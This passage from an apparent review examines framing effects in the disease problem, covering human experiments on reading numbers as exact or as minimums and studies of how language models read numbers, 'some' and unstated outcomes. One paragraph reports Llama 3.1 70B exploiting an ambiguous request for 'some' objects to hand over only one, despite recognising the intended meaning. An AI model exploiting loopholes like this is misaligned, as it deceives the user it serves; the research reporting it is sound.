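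The reversal doesn't require an even spread of belief. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in the exact reading and gives the lower-bound reading 5%. The sure option is then worth 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 400 = 210 expected survivors in the gain frame and 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 100 = 195 in the loss frame. The two options tie at 200 on the exact reading, so even a slight doubt about the numbers decides the choice.

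The lower-bound reading makes a coherent reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a risk-averse agent may not reverse its choice. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of survivors. The gamble then has an expected utility of ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The sure option in the loss frame, with belief again spread evenly from 0 to 200, has an expected utility of about 9.4. This agent takes the sure option in both frames.

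Prospect theory predicts a gap in the same direction. Changing how the numbers are read while keeping "saved" and "die" could help separate the two explanations. If the options read "at most 200" and "at most 400", the ranges swap, and an agent that maximises expected survivors should show the opposite reversal.

### The unstated remainder

The sure option's description, unlike the gamble's, doesn't account for all 600 people. It leaves out what happens to 400 people in the gain frame and 200 in the loss frame. Mandel observes that this makes the supposedly certain option seem less certain than the gamble.

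Readers can work out by subtraction what happens to the people an option doesn't mention. In *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, Claus points out that readers might instead guess that some of these people share the fate of those mentioned. The sure option would then save 200 + *n* people in the gain frame and let 400 + *n* die in the loss frame. Claus treats the lower-bound reading as a variant of this idea, but interpreting a number is different from filling a gap in the text. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" fixes the number but still doesn't mention the other 400.

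Stating the remainder also fixes the number. In "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the two numbers add up to the total of 600, so neither can be higher, even if both are read as minimums. But the longer sentence also puts the bad outcome next to the good one, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* found that choices depend on which of these outcomes a description includes. So if a framing gap disappears once the description is complete, a change in how people read the number is only one possible reason.

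### When context supports a minimum

Claus and Walch note that there is no independent evidence that a disease scenario leads people to read numbers as minimums. The case for that reading has to come from the details of the problem, and some of them support it while others count against it.

The figures are estimates for a programme that hasn't started. If a planner promises 200 rescues and delivers 250, few people would complain, but delivering 150 would be a failure. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, suggest that listeners may read a number as a minimum if they think the speaker is being cautious. Fisher adds that the speaker may not know how many people beyond the first 200 will survive, so the reader would have no reason to infer "and no more". Leaving out the remaining people could also be a hint that their outcome is uncertain, since the gamble's description accounts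 for everyone.

This reasoning works better in the gain frame than in the loss frame. A planner who is cautious about deaths gives a maximum, so "400 people will die" would mean that at most 400 will. That leaves 200 to 600 survivors, the same range as "at least 200 people will be saved", so the two descriptions are still equivalent. They differ only if the reader also treats "400" as a minimum, which is possible because early death tolls in the news are often counts that may still rise.

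The two frames can also become equivalent when the reader knows what causes the numbers. In one of Mandel's examples, there are only 200 vaccines. "200 people will be saved" then naturally means at most 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, so both allow 0 to 200 survivors. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over that range expects 100 survivors in either frame and takes the gamble both times.

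Other details favour the exact reading. Fisher argues that the instruction to assume exact scientific estimates counts against the lower-bound reading, although the word "estimates" leaves some room for doubt. *A "de-Fregean" semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals* (Kennedy, 2015) shows why the speaker's knowledge matters. When a flight attendant says that the plane has six emergency exits, passengers understand exactly six. "At least six" would alarm them, because it suggests that the attendant doesn't know the number. An author who provides exact estimates presumably knows the number.

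A person can be certain that at least 200 people will be saved, so adding "for certain" to the sure option supports the exact reading only if the reader takes it to settle the whole outcome. The format of the question is probably a stronger clue. The reader has to choose between two options whose outcomes the author has fixed, and 200 is one-third of 600, which matches the gamble's one-third chance of success. Anyone who notices the match has good reason to think the numbers are exact.

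Some readings fall in between. Mandel and Kelly suggest that people may take "half" to mean about half, and more likely above it than below. A reader who treats 200 and 400 this way would expect slightly more than 200 people to survive in the gain frame and slightly fewer than 200 in the loss frame. If the options were otherwise tied, that difference would be enough to reverse the reader's preference.

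### Does the word itself have to mean "at least"?

Mandel's earlier experiments found that many people report reading "200" as "at least 200", and he concludes that these people don't violate description invariance when their choices change with the wording. Mandel and Kelly go further, arguing that researchers can't simply declare two statements equivalent if the people reading them disagree.

Fisher accepts that this could explain the choices but argues that it doesn't by itself justify them. If "200" meant exactly 200, a person who took it as a minimum and then chose sensibly would still have made a mistake in interpreting the number. Fully justifying the person's choice therefore requires showing that "at least 200" was the correct reading in context.

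Fisher's analysis implies that this neither follows from nor requires Horn and Levinson's view that "200" means "at least 200". Even if they are right, a reader who knows that the estimates are exact may still have to infer "and no more". And if Breheny is right that "200" means exactly 200, context could still legitimately make the sentence convey a minimum. On Geurts's account, the reader needs a reason to choose the secondary sense over the dominant one, and on Carston's, a reason to fill in the neutral meaning as a minimum.

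Fisher argues that choosing between these accounts is partly philosophical, because it depends on where the boundary lies between what words mean and what speakers convey by using them. The boundary could depend on linguistic convention, on a difference between mental processes, or on what a speaker can't take back. To test the last criterion, suppose an official announces that 200 people will be saved, and 350 survive. The official could probably stand by the statement at a press briefing. If the official had presented 200 as an exact scientific estimate, the estimate would have been wrong.

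Whether preferences are coherent depends on the outcomes the chooser has in mind. Someone who reads both numbers as minimums and reverses their choice can have coherent preferences, even if they misunderstood the question. To interpret a reversal, researchers therefore need to know which reading the respondent used, and they can't tell from the two choices alone, whether the respondent is a person or a language model.

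## Experiments on number readings in people

The lower-bound reading makes a reversal in the disease problem coherent, but it explains people's choices only if they read the numbers that way and choose accordingly. Psychologists have mostly tested this by rewording the sure option, and less often by asking people what they thought the numbers meant.

### Two early papers

R. R. Macdonald's *Credible Conceptions and Implausible Probabilities* (1986) suggested that the meaning of a framing effect depends on how respondents interpret the numbers. Claus and Walch cite it and a 1995 paper by the psychologist Kühberger as forerunners of Mandel's argument.

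Kühberger varied which parts of the outcome the sure option stated. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews the results. The framing effect disappeared when both options were complete. It reversed when the sure option stated only what would not happen ("400 people will not be saved" in the gain frame, "200 people will not die" in the loss frame).

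Both results fit a lower-bound reading. If at least 400 people will not be saved, at most 200 survive, and if at least 200 will not die, at least 200 survive, so the sure option is now worse in the gain frame. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people like options whose descriptions mention something good and dislike those that mention something bad.

### Mandel's experiments

In the second experiment of *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), Mandel separated these ideas by giving some people the original disease problem and telling others that "exactly" 200 people would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die. Simmons and Nelson (2013) give the percentages in *Exactly*, a blog post about the paper. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame, a gap of 32 percentage points. With "exactly", 59% chose it in the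 gain frame and 43% in the loss frame, a gap of 16 points.

The gap halved with "exactly", and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. But the reduction was not significant either (p = .293), so the result doesn't establish that "exactly" made a difference. Each wording had only about 38 people per frame. A rough calculation from these percentages gives the 16-point reduction a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to 47, so the data are compatible with "exactly" removing the whole effect or making it larger. The entire change came from the loss frame, where 17 points amounts to six or seven people. Choices hardly changed in the gain frame, where ruling out extra survivors should have made the sure option less attractive.

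A third wording, with "at least" in place of "exactly", produced a larger effect than the plain numbers did. This shows that people respond to a minimum when the text states one, but not that they read a plain number as a minimum.

Mandel's third experiment placed the 600 people in a war-torn region. Participants chose a plan, then said whether they had taken "200" or "400" to mean at least, exactly or at most that number. Mandel reports that 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared among those who answered "at least" but not among those who answered "exactly". He also compared each choice with the person's own readings of both options, and 76% had picked the option that was better on those readings.

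This is the most direct evidence for the lower-bound explanation, but Mandel and Kelly note that only 50 participants saw the standard wording. Thirty per cent of 50 is 15, so each frame had only seven or eight exact readers, far too few to establish that exact readers show no framing effect.

Other participants in the same experiment read a sure option that stated both outcomes, either "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" or "400 people will die and 200 people will not die". The share answering "at least" fell to 24%, while "exactly" rose to 59% and "at most" to 17%. The frame no longer had a detectable effect on choices.

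Context also changed how people read the numbers. When the problem explained that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% took "200" as a maximum in the gain frame and 64% took "400" as a minimum in the loss frame. With the standard disease problem, 58% and 54% had answered "at least". Jou and colleagues had found in 1996 that the vaccine explanation removed the framing effect. That makes sense if readers choose by the range of outcomes, because the explanation makes that range the same in both frames. But the explanation also helps readers work out what happens to everyone else, so it changes more than how they read one number.

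### The replication

Simmons and Nelson repeated the "exactly" experiment in December 2013, before Mandel's paper appeared in print. They recruited about 98 people per cell (one wording in one frame) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. At that size, the margin of error on a framing gap is about 14 points, compared with 22 in Mandel's experiment.

They found a strong framing effect despite "exactly" (p < .001). They also used the measure Mandel had given more weight, a scale of how strongly people preferred one option, and it didn't reproduce his result either. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn then told them that he ran the disease problem in class every year with "exactly" in the text. Over the two most recent years, with 250 students, 63% had chosen the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. That 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found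 without "exactly".

Mandel welcomed the replication. He said the 150 words the blog offered him were too few, and published a longer reply on his own website. His later experiments are more informative than the exchange. In Mandel and Kapler (2018), *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, people imagined that a $600 investment had gone bad. They could keep "exactly one-third ($200)" for sure, or take exactly a one-third chance of keeping everything. The loss frame described the same options as losing exactly two-thirds or taking a chance of losing nothing.

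Framing effects appeared in both experiments. Among 190 students, 75% took the sure option in the gain frame and 51% in the loss frame. Among 316 Mechanical Turk workers, the figures were 65% and 48%. Mandel and Kapler concluded that the "exactly" condition from 2014, with 76 people in all, had been too small to detect an effect of this size. The gap in that condition was 16 points, close to the 17 points among the workers. Mandel's own data now support his critics' view that framing effects occur even with the word "exactly", although the effect may be somewhat smaller.

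Claus and Walch found the same in German, where *genau* means "exactly". Each of their 52 students answered both frames, with unrelated language tasks in between. Twenty-seven took the sure option in the gain frame and 18 in the loss frame, again a gap of 17 percentage points.

### "Some" against "none"

If people know that 200 means exactly 200 and still reverse their choices, the reversal must have another explanation. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd (1991) applied to framing in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, holds that people prefer to reason with the gist of information rather than its exact details. According to *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, a study that repeated some of the theory's main tests, adults start with the simplest gist and make more precise comparisons only if that gist doesn't distinguish the options.

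The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some or none. In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will". The options differ only in the possibility that nobody is saved, which makes the gamble less attractive. In the loss frame, the options become "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will", and the possibility that nobody dies makes the gamble more attractive. "Exactly 200" is still "some", so the theory predicts a framing effect with or without the word "exactly".

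The best-known tests of fuzzy-trace theory delete part of the gamble. For example, the gain frame might offer a choice between "200 people will be saved" and "a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved", without adding that otherwise nobody is saved. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has no value, so a reader who fills in the missing part should value the gamble as before, and the framing effect should remain. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will vanish, because both options now reduce to "some people are saved". If the other part is deleted instead, the choice is between "200 people will be saved" and "a two-thirds probability that nobody will be saved". Fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger effect here, because the choice is now between saving some people and saving none.

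Several experiments have found both results. DeKay included these wordings in a test of 1,697 American adults, who each made choices in four scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows the wordings with the numbers from the original problem.

| Wording | Chose gamble, gain frame | Chose gamble, loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
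| Gamble without its zero outcome ("nobody") | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Gamble without its nonzero outcome ("600 people") | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Sure option states only what will not happen | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

These large swings are hard to explain with prospect theory, but they don't distinguish fuzzy-trace theory from the lower-bound reading. DeKay points out that a reader can put "at least" in front of an incomplete gamble too. "At least a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved" allows a better outcome, just as "at least 200" does, so neither option gains an advantage. "At least a two-thirds probability that nobody will be saved" allows only a worse outcome, which makes the sure option look even better. In its simplest form, the lower-bound explanation predicts the same pattern of vanishing and growing effects as fuzzy-trace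 theory.

Another of DeKay's results does count against the idea that lower-bound readings drive people's choices. The wording of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option. If those readings drove choices, the sure option's wording should have mattered more, because Mandel's participants had reported them more often for incomplete sure options than for incomplete gambles.

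In *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation* (2016), Chick, Reyna and Corbin tested the role of ambiguity by training participants to complete any incomplete description, so that a person who read that 200 would be saved knew to add that 400 would not. The framing effect remained. Claus and Walch also count this study among those that found an effect with "exactly" in the sure option. "Exactly" fixes the number but leaves the remainder unstated, whereas trained participants could fill in the remainder themselves, even though the text still mentioned only the people saved or only the people who die.

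### Estimating "half"

In 2024, Mandel and Kelly ran three experiments, with 902, 431 and 755 participants, that involved no choice between options. In the first two, people read an intelligence analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive". Other versions replaced "survive" with "die" or "likely" with "unlikely", and some gave the probability in numbers. Participants then estimated exactly how many civilians would survive or die.

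Someone who reads "half" as exactly half should answer 500 when the forecast is likely. Someone who reads it as a minimum should give a higher number, of survivors in one frame and of deaths in the other. When the forecast is unlikely the prediction turns round, because if at least half probably won't survive, fewer than half probably will. The mean estimates of survivors in the first experiment followed this pattern:

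| Forecast | "Half will survive" | "Half will die" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 554 | 465 |
| Unlikely | 424 | 633 |

The pattern held in all three experiments. In the first two, about 69% of people gave an estimate of 500 or more for the outcome named in the forecast, and leaving out those who answered exactly 500 barely changed that percentage.

If people who read the number as a lower bound had simply misunderstood it, they should have done worse at related tasks. Mandel and Kelly measured numeracy (skill with numbers) and checked whether people's probabilities were coherent. For example, the chance that "zero or more" civilians survive has to be 100%, and about three-quarters of participants got that wrong. People with lower numeracy tended to give more incoherent answers. Estimates that fitted "at least half" were not correlated with incoherence in either experiment that measured it, and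 they were correlated with higher numeracy in the first experiment and in one of the three scenarios in the third. These correlations were tiny (0.13 in the first experiment), so they are better evidence that the lower-bound reading isn't a mistake than that it reflects skill.

In the third experiment, the pattern also appeared in a scenario about the number of boys or girls born at a hospital, where neither outcome is good or bad. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that "survive" makes people hopeful and "die" makes them gloomy, whatever they think "half" means. The pattern was weaker than in the scenario about refugees but stronger than in the one about endangered species.

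That experiment also asked people directly what "half" meant, and their answers gave less support to a strict minimum. The most common answer was "roughly half", at 40% to 43% depending on the scenario. "At least half" got 19% to 26%, about as many as "at most half". Among those who said "roughly" and didn't estimate exactly 500, between 59% and 67% gave estimates that leaned in the direction a minimum would predict. The average shift was also modest, with a mean estimate of 554 survivors, whereas a person who thought every number from 500 to 1,000 equally likely would estimate 750. These answers fit the in-between reading described earlier, "about half, and more likely above it than below", better than a strict minimum. The experiments didn't test whether such a reading changes choices in the disease problem, and they used "half" with an uncertain forecast instead of "200" with a sure option.

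### What each rewording removes

The two standard ways of removing the ambiguity affect the frame differently. Adding "exactly" makes the number unambiguous and keeps the frame, since the gain version still mentions only people saved and the loss version only people who die. Completing the description also makes the number unambiguous, but both versions then mention the people saved and the people who die, which removes most of the difference in framing.

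Kühberger and Mandel both found that the framing effect disappears when the options are described completely, but this doesn't show that readers had been reading "200" as "at least 200". The experiments with "exactly" test that separately, and the effect mostly survives in them.

The framing effect doesn't disappear altogether when the options are described completely. DeKay's participants took the gamble 25% of the time in the complete gain frame and 35% in the complete loss frame. Earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete options, too few to detect a 10-point gap reliably, whereas DeKay had 477. Misreading can't easily explain the remaining gap, because each version states what happens to everyone. DeKay's preferred explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than the gamble's "no people will be saved". This would make the complete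 sure option look slightly better in the gain frame, and by the same logic "200 people will not die" would make it look slightly worse in the loss frame.

The other way to find out how people read a number is to ask them, but asking after they choose can bias their answers. Mandel's participants reported their readings immediately after choosing. Someone who has just chosen to save 200 people for certain can justify the choice by saying that 200 meant "at least 200". The framing effect would then be concentrated among people who answered "at least", even if their reading had not influenced their choice.

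In 2022, Claus gave people unrelated tasks between the choices and the question about how they had read the numbers. 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, compared with 30% in Mandel's standard condition. The framing effect appeared among exact readers as well as the rest. The higher share of exact readings fits the suspicion that some of Mandel's "at least" answers were justifications of choices already made. It isn't decisive, because after the delay people may have forgotten how they read the sentence and reported what the number would normally mean. Asking before the choice wouldn't solve the problem, since the question itself could make people think about minimums.

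Claus and Walch avoided self-reports by comparing two phrases that set the same limit. "At most 200" and "up to 200" both rule out more than 200, and people gave similar ranges for both when asked how many would be saved or die. With "up to", people chose the sure option 59% of the time in the gain frame and 45% in the loss frame, which is the usual direction. With "at most", the direction reversed, with 42% choosing it in the gain frame and 56% in the loss frame.

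Claus and Walch had expected both "at most" and "up to" to produce a reversal if the range of outcomes mattered. But they also adjusted the gamble's probabilities, which complicates that prediction. In the gain frame, the sure option allowed 0 to 200 survivors, and the gamble, with a chance of success of at most one-third, allowed an average of 0 to 200. In the loss frame, both options allowed 200 to 600 survivors. Someone who looked only at the ranges would therefore have no reason to prefer either option in either frame. Either way, the ranges can't explain why two phrases that set the same limit moved choices in opposite directions. Claus and Walch think that "at most" draws attention to the people who are not saved or do not die, while "up to" doesn't.

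### How much the number reading explains

The experiments that put "exactly" in the sure option give the best estimate of what remains once the number is fixed.

| Participants | Chose sure option, gain / loss | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandel's second experiment, 76 people | 59% / 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes, 250 students | 63% / 25% | 38 |
| Mandel and Kapler, 190 students | 75% / 51% | 24 |
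| Mandel and Kapler, 316 online workers | 65% / 48% | 17 |
| Claus and Walch, 52 students | 52% / 35% | 17 |

The gap never disappears, but most of these groups had no comparison group that read the plain numbers. Mandel and Kapler instead compared their result with a 1998 review by Kühberger. Their two experiments averaged a standardised effect of 0.42, while the review found 0.57 across 80 studies of disease-type problems. Taken at face value, fixing the number removes about a quarter of the effect. But the confidence interval around 0.42 runs from 0.22 to 0.62, so the true reduction could be more than half or nothing, and the scenarios and participants also differed.

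DeKay's results suggest an upper limit on how much of the framing effect comes from people reading the numbers as lower bounds. Completing both descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 points to 10. If completion settles the number for nearly everyone, the lower-bound reading can account for at most that 14-point reduction, or about 60% of the standard effect. Its share is probably well below that, because completion also removed most of the contrast between a good description and a bad one, and the effect largely survives when "exactly" fixes the number but leaves that contrast in place.

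A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for the average, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. It may also vary widely between people. The lower-bound reading may fully explain the choices of someone who takes "200" to mean "at least 200", and explain none of the choices of someone who takes it to mean "exactly 200".

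## How language models read numbers and unstated remainders

A language model could in principle show a framing gap for the reason Mandel proposed for people, by reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400." For this explanation to hold, the model would have to read the numbers as minimums, and its choice would have to depend on that reading. Several experiments on number words and related words such as "some" bear on the first condition, but very little evidence bears on the second.

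### The missing experiment

None of the disease-type tests described earlier compares plain numbers with numbers modified by "exactly" or "at least" in both frames, or asks the model which reading it used. No other study seems to have done either.

Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 with prompts that included the word "Exactly". They had no version without the word for comparison, so we can't tell whether it reduced the gap between framings.

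The other is the set of paraphrases that Chandramouli and Gernand used. Two of them contain "exactly", a gain-frame version of the outbreak and a loss-frame version of the storm. They belong to different sets of paraphrases, so no scenario has the word in both frames, and the paper gives no separate result for either. Even the sure options without "exactly" aren't bare numbers, because each includes some form of "for certain", "definite" or "guaranteed".

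### Numbers as prices

The closest evidence on number words concerns prices. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people from an earlier experiment. In one item, Daniel has bought an electric kettle, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and he says it cost 47 dollars. The model then estimates the probability that the kettle cost 50 dollars. Other items involved a watch or a laptop, and stated prices ranged from 50 to just over 10,000 dollars.

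People tend to interpret a round price such as 50 dollars as approximate and a non-round one such as 48 dollars as exact. The models instead strongly favored an exact reading of round prices. They were also less likely than people to treat an absurd price as an exaggeration. Their estimates correlated only moderately with people's (0.37 to 0.53), although the models were good at estimating what kettles, watches and laptops normally cost.

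The numbers 200, 400 and 600 are all round, so these results suggest that the same models would read them as exact. But Tsvilodub and colleagues were studying exaggeration and rounding, and they didn't test whether models read numbers as lower bounds. Prices also give a reader little reason to think of a minimum, since Daniel knows what he paid and hardly anyone says "it cost 50 dollars" to mean that it cost at least 50. The forecasts in the disease problem give more reason to do so, because a planner might be cautious or uncertain.

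### "Some" and "not all"

There is much more work on "some", which is relevant here because, on Horn and Levinson's account, numbers behave the same way. If models treat the two alike, a model that reads "some" as "some and possibly all" should also tend to read "200" as "200 and possibly more".

Whether models infer "not all" from "some" appears to depend heavily on the question. *Neither True nor False* (2026) had models label sentences as true, false or neither. One group of sentences was true if "some" allows "all", but not if it implies "not all". When the prompt contained no worked examples, every model labelled all of these sentences true. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of "not all" readings reached 15% at most. But in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), which asked models to recognise what a speaker had implied,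 Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score on "some" and "all".

The two results are compatible because a question about truth invites a logical answer, while a question about a speaker's beliefs invites an inference. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every such item right even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, so they could evidently guess the expected answer without interpreting "some".

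Older models seemed to interpret "some" as "not all". In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) took 198 sentences with "some" and measured whether each model's internal representation of the sentence was closer to that of a "not all" version or a "possibly all" version. "Not all" was closer for 170 sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2, two early language models. However, the test measured only similarity between sentences, and neither model had to act on an interpretation.

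*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model's answers to the same items with different amounts of thinking, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In a typical item, a speaker says that some boys play, and the model has to say whether it would infer that the speaker believes not all boys play. Other items tested whether the model takes "or" to mean "not both". The table shows how the share of these inferences changed, in percentage points, from little or no thinking to full thinking.

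| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 |

Thinking led 30 of the 40 open models tested to read "some", "or" or both more literally. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved towards reading "some" as "not all" with thinking, but Claude's shift reversed when the question had three possible answers instead of yes and no.

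The effect depends on how long the model thinks. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and asked for an answer, it inferred "not all" from "some" 37 points more often than without thinking. After 1,024 tokens, it did so 22 points less often than without thinking. The model seems to consider the everyday meaning first, then reject it after checking what the sentence strictly entails.

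None of the items described in the paper involves a number, but the result allows an indirect check on the lower-bound explanation. If models treat numbers like "some", more thinking should push most of them towards "at least 200" and "at least 400", which would widen the framing gap in a model that maximises expected survivors. Ge and colleagues instead found that reasoning models were insensitive to the frame, while conversational models were sensitive to it. So either models don't treat numbers like "some", or their reading of numbers doesn't produce most of their framing gap. The check is loose because the two studies used different models, and because a reasoning model could avoid a gap by computing the averages and breaking the tie the same way each time.

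Words like "some" and "most" also matter if a model reduces the numbers to a gist, as people do according to fuzzy-trace theory. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2023) asked people to replace percentages in Wikipedia sentences with words. On average, "some" stood for about 22% and "most" for about 69%. By that standard, 200 of 600 people are "some" and 400 of 600 are "most", so the gist of the sure option would be "some people are saved" in one frame and "most people die" in the other. This contrast is sharper than in the theory's simplest version, where both amounts are "some". It is unknown whether models reduce the disease problem in this way.

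### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model what it took "200" to mean may not show which reading it used when it chose. People's answers to this question might justify a choice they had already made. With models, there is also evidence that the answer depends on how the researcher asks, and that a model can recognise the intended reading but act on a different one.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the same inference in two ways, using 60 word pairs such as "good" and "excellent". One method compared the probabilities a model gave to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The other asked the model directly which conclusion follows. The two measures correlated weakly, typically between 0.10 and 0.25. Small Qwen2 models hardly ever showed the inference on the first measure, but several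 scored almost perfectly on the second when they saw both conclusions side by side. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what models do with an ambiguous word. They told a model to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so even when it had 10,000. Yet in a separate multiple-choice question, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

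Llama had an incentive to use the stingy reading, while the disease problem offers no such incentive. Other models, including the Qwen 2.5 family, usually gave more than one object. Still, the experiment shows that a model can correctly identify the intended meaning but base its choice on another. Asking a model whether it read "200" as exact therefore may not reveal what its choice depends on. Rewording the options and checking whether its choices change is a better test.

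### The outbreak that "affects" 600 people

Chandramouli and Gernand suspected that the two outbreak scenarios were not exact complements. The gain version leaves out a number, and it also leaves open the possibility that someone whom the programme doesn't save might fall ill and recover. This is because the outbreak is expected to "affect" 600 people, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's disease was expected to kill 600.

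This doesn't automatically favour the sure option, because both options still have the same expected number of deaths. If an unsaved person dies with probability *d*, the expected number in the gain frame is 400*d* for the sure option and ⅔ × 600*d* = 400*d* for the gamble. In the loss frame, both options have 400 expected deaths.

A gap between the frames is coherent only if the model fills in the two options differently. Suppose it reads "no one is saved" to mean that all 600 people die, but assumes that half of the 400 people the sure option doesn't mention recover. In the gain frame, the sure option then has 200 expected deaths and the gamble has 400. In the loss frame, the text specifies what happens to everyone, and the options tie at 400 expected deaths. A model that minimises expected deaths would take the sure option in the gain frame and could choose either option in the loss frame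 without being inconsistent.

The information cards give some indirect evidence about whether the missing part mattered. The benefits card stated that the sure option "Guarantees 200 people saved", which the death wording leaves out. The models opened this card more often as the limit rose. The table compares how often they opened it across all scenarios with the framing gap on the mirrored scenarios. Nearly all of that gap came from the outbreak worded as deaths.

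| Card limit | GPT-4.1 opened benefits card | GPT-4.1 gap (points) | GPT-4o opened benefits card | GPT-4o gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 22 | 36% | 29 |
| 3 | 46% | 12 | 66% | 17 |
| 4 | 82% | 7 | 89% | 10 |

For these two models, the gap shrank as they read the missing half more often. We would expect this if the unstated remainder contributed to the gap, and it happened even though the same card also gave the gamble's chance of saving everyone. They also read more of the other cards, however. GPT-4o-mini opened the benefits card more often at higher limits too (41%, 74% and 86%), but its overall gap grew from 36 points to 66. The unstated remainder may therefore explain part of the pattern in two models, but it can't be a general rule.

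GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still had gaps once they could read cards, but those gaps nearly vanish without the outbreak scenarios. If the outbreak scenarios aren't equivalent, the remaining gaps are poor evidence of incoherence. The much larger gaps with no cards are harder to dismiss, because every model had a gap of at least 23 points on the original four scenarios, none of which mentions death.

### Inferring utilities from forced choices

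The best documented case of an unstated remainder changing a model's choices comes from research on values rather than framing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether a model's preferences fit a single utility function, and then infer its values from that function.

The researchers gave the model two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state it would prefer, A or B. The main set has 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They used 8,965 comparisons rather than all 124,750 possible pairs, and chose many of the comparisons because they were close or involved outcomes that the model had seldom compared.

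They then assigned each outcome *x* a utility that varies randomly around a mean *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

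The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted its choice in 92% of the comparisons that the researchers had held back, while utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%. Larger models had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent preferences.

To compare the value of different lives, they used outcomes in which some number *N* of people from a group *X* are saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each group:

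*U*ₓ(*N*) = *a*ₓ ln *N* + *b*ₓ.

An exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two groups' utility curves have the same height. If the two groups share the slope *a*, the rate is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), so a modest difference in utility can become a large ratio. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### The rerun with both fates stated

A reader of the paper reran the released code on GPT-4o and posted the results in an online discussion. The original options don't state what happens to the other group. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved. The reader's version added the deaths, so the first option became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and the second became 500 Muslims saved and 600 Christians dead. If choosing one option means giving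 up the other, both versions describe the same choice.

| Group | Value of one life, original wording | Value of one life, both fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives, and one atheist life was worth 5.9 Christian lives. When the wording stated both fates, the ratios fell to 1.7 and 1.4, but the order of the groups stayed the same. Because exchange rates are exponentials, their logarithms better reflect the change in utility. The natural logarithm of the atheist-Christian ratio fell from 1.77 to 0.34, so the utility gap between the two groups shrank to about a fifth of its size, assuming the slope stayed the same.

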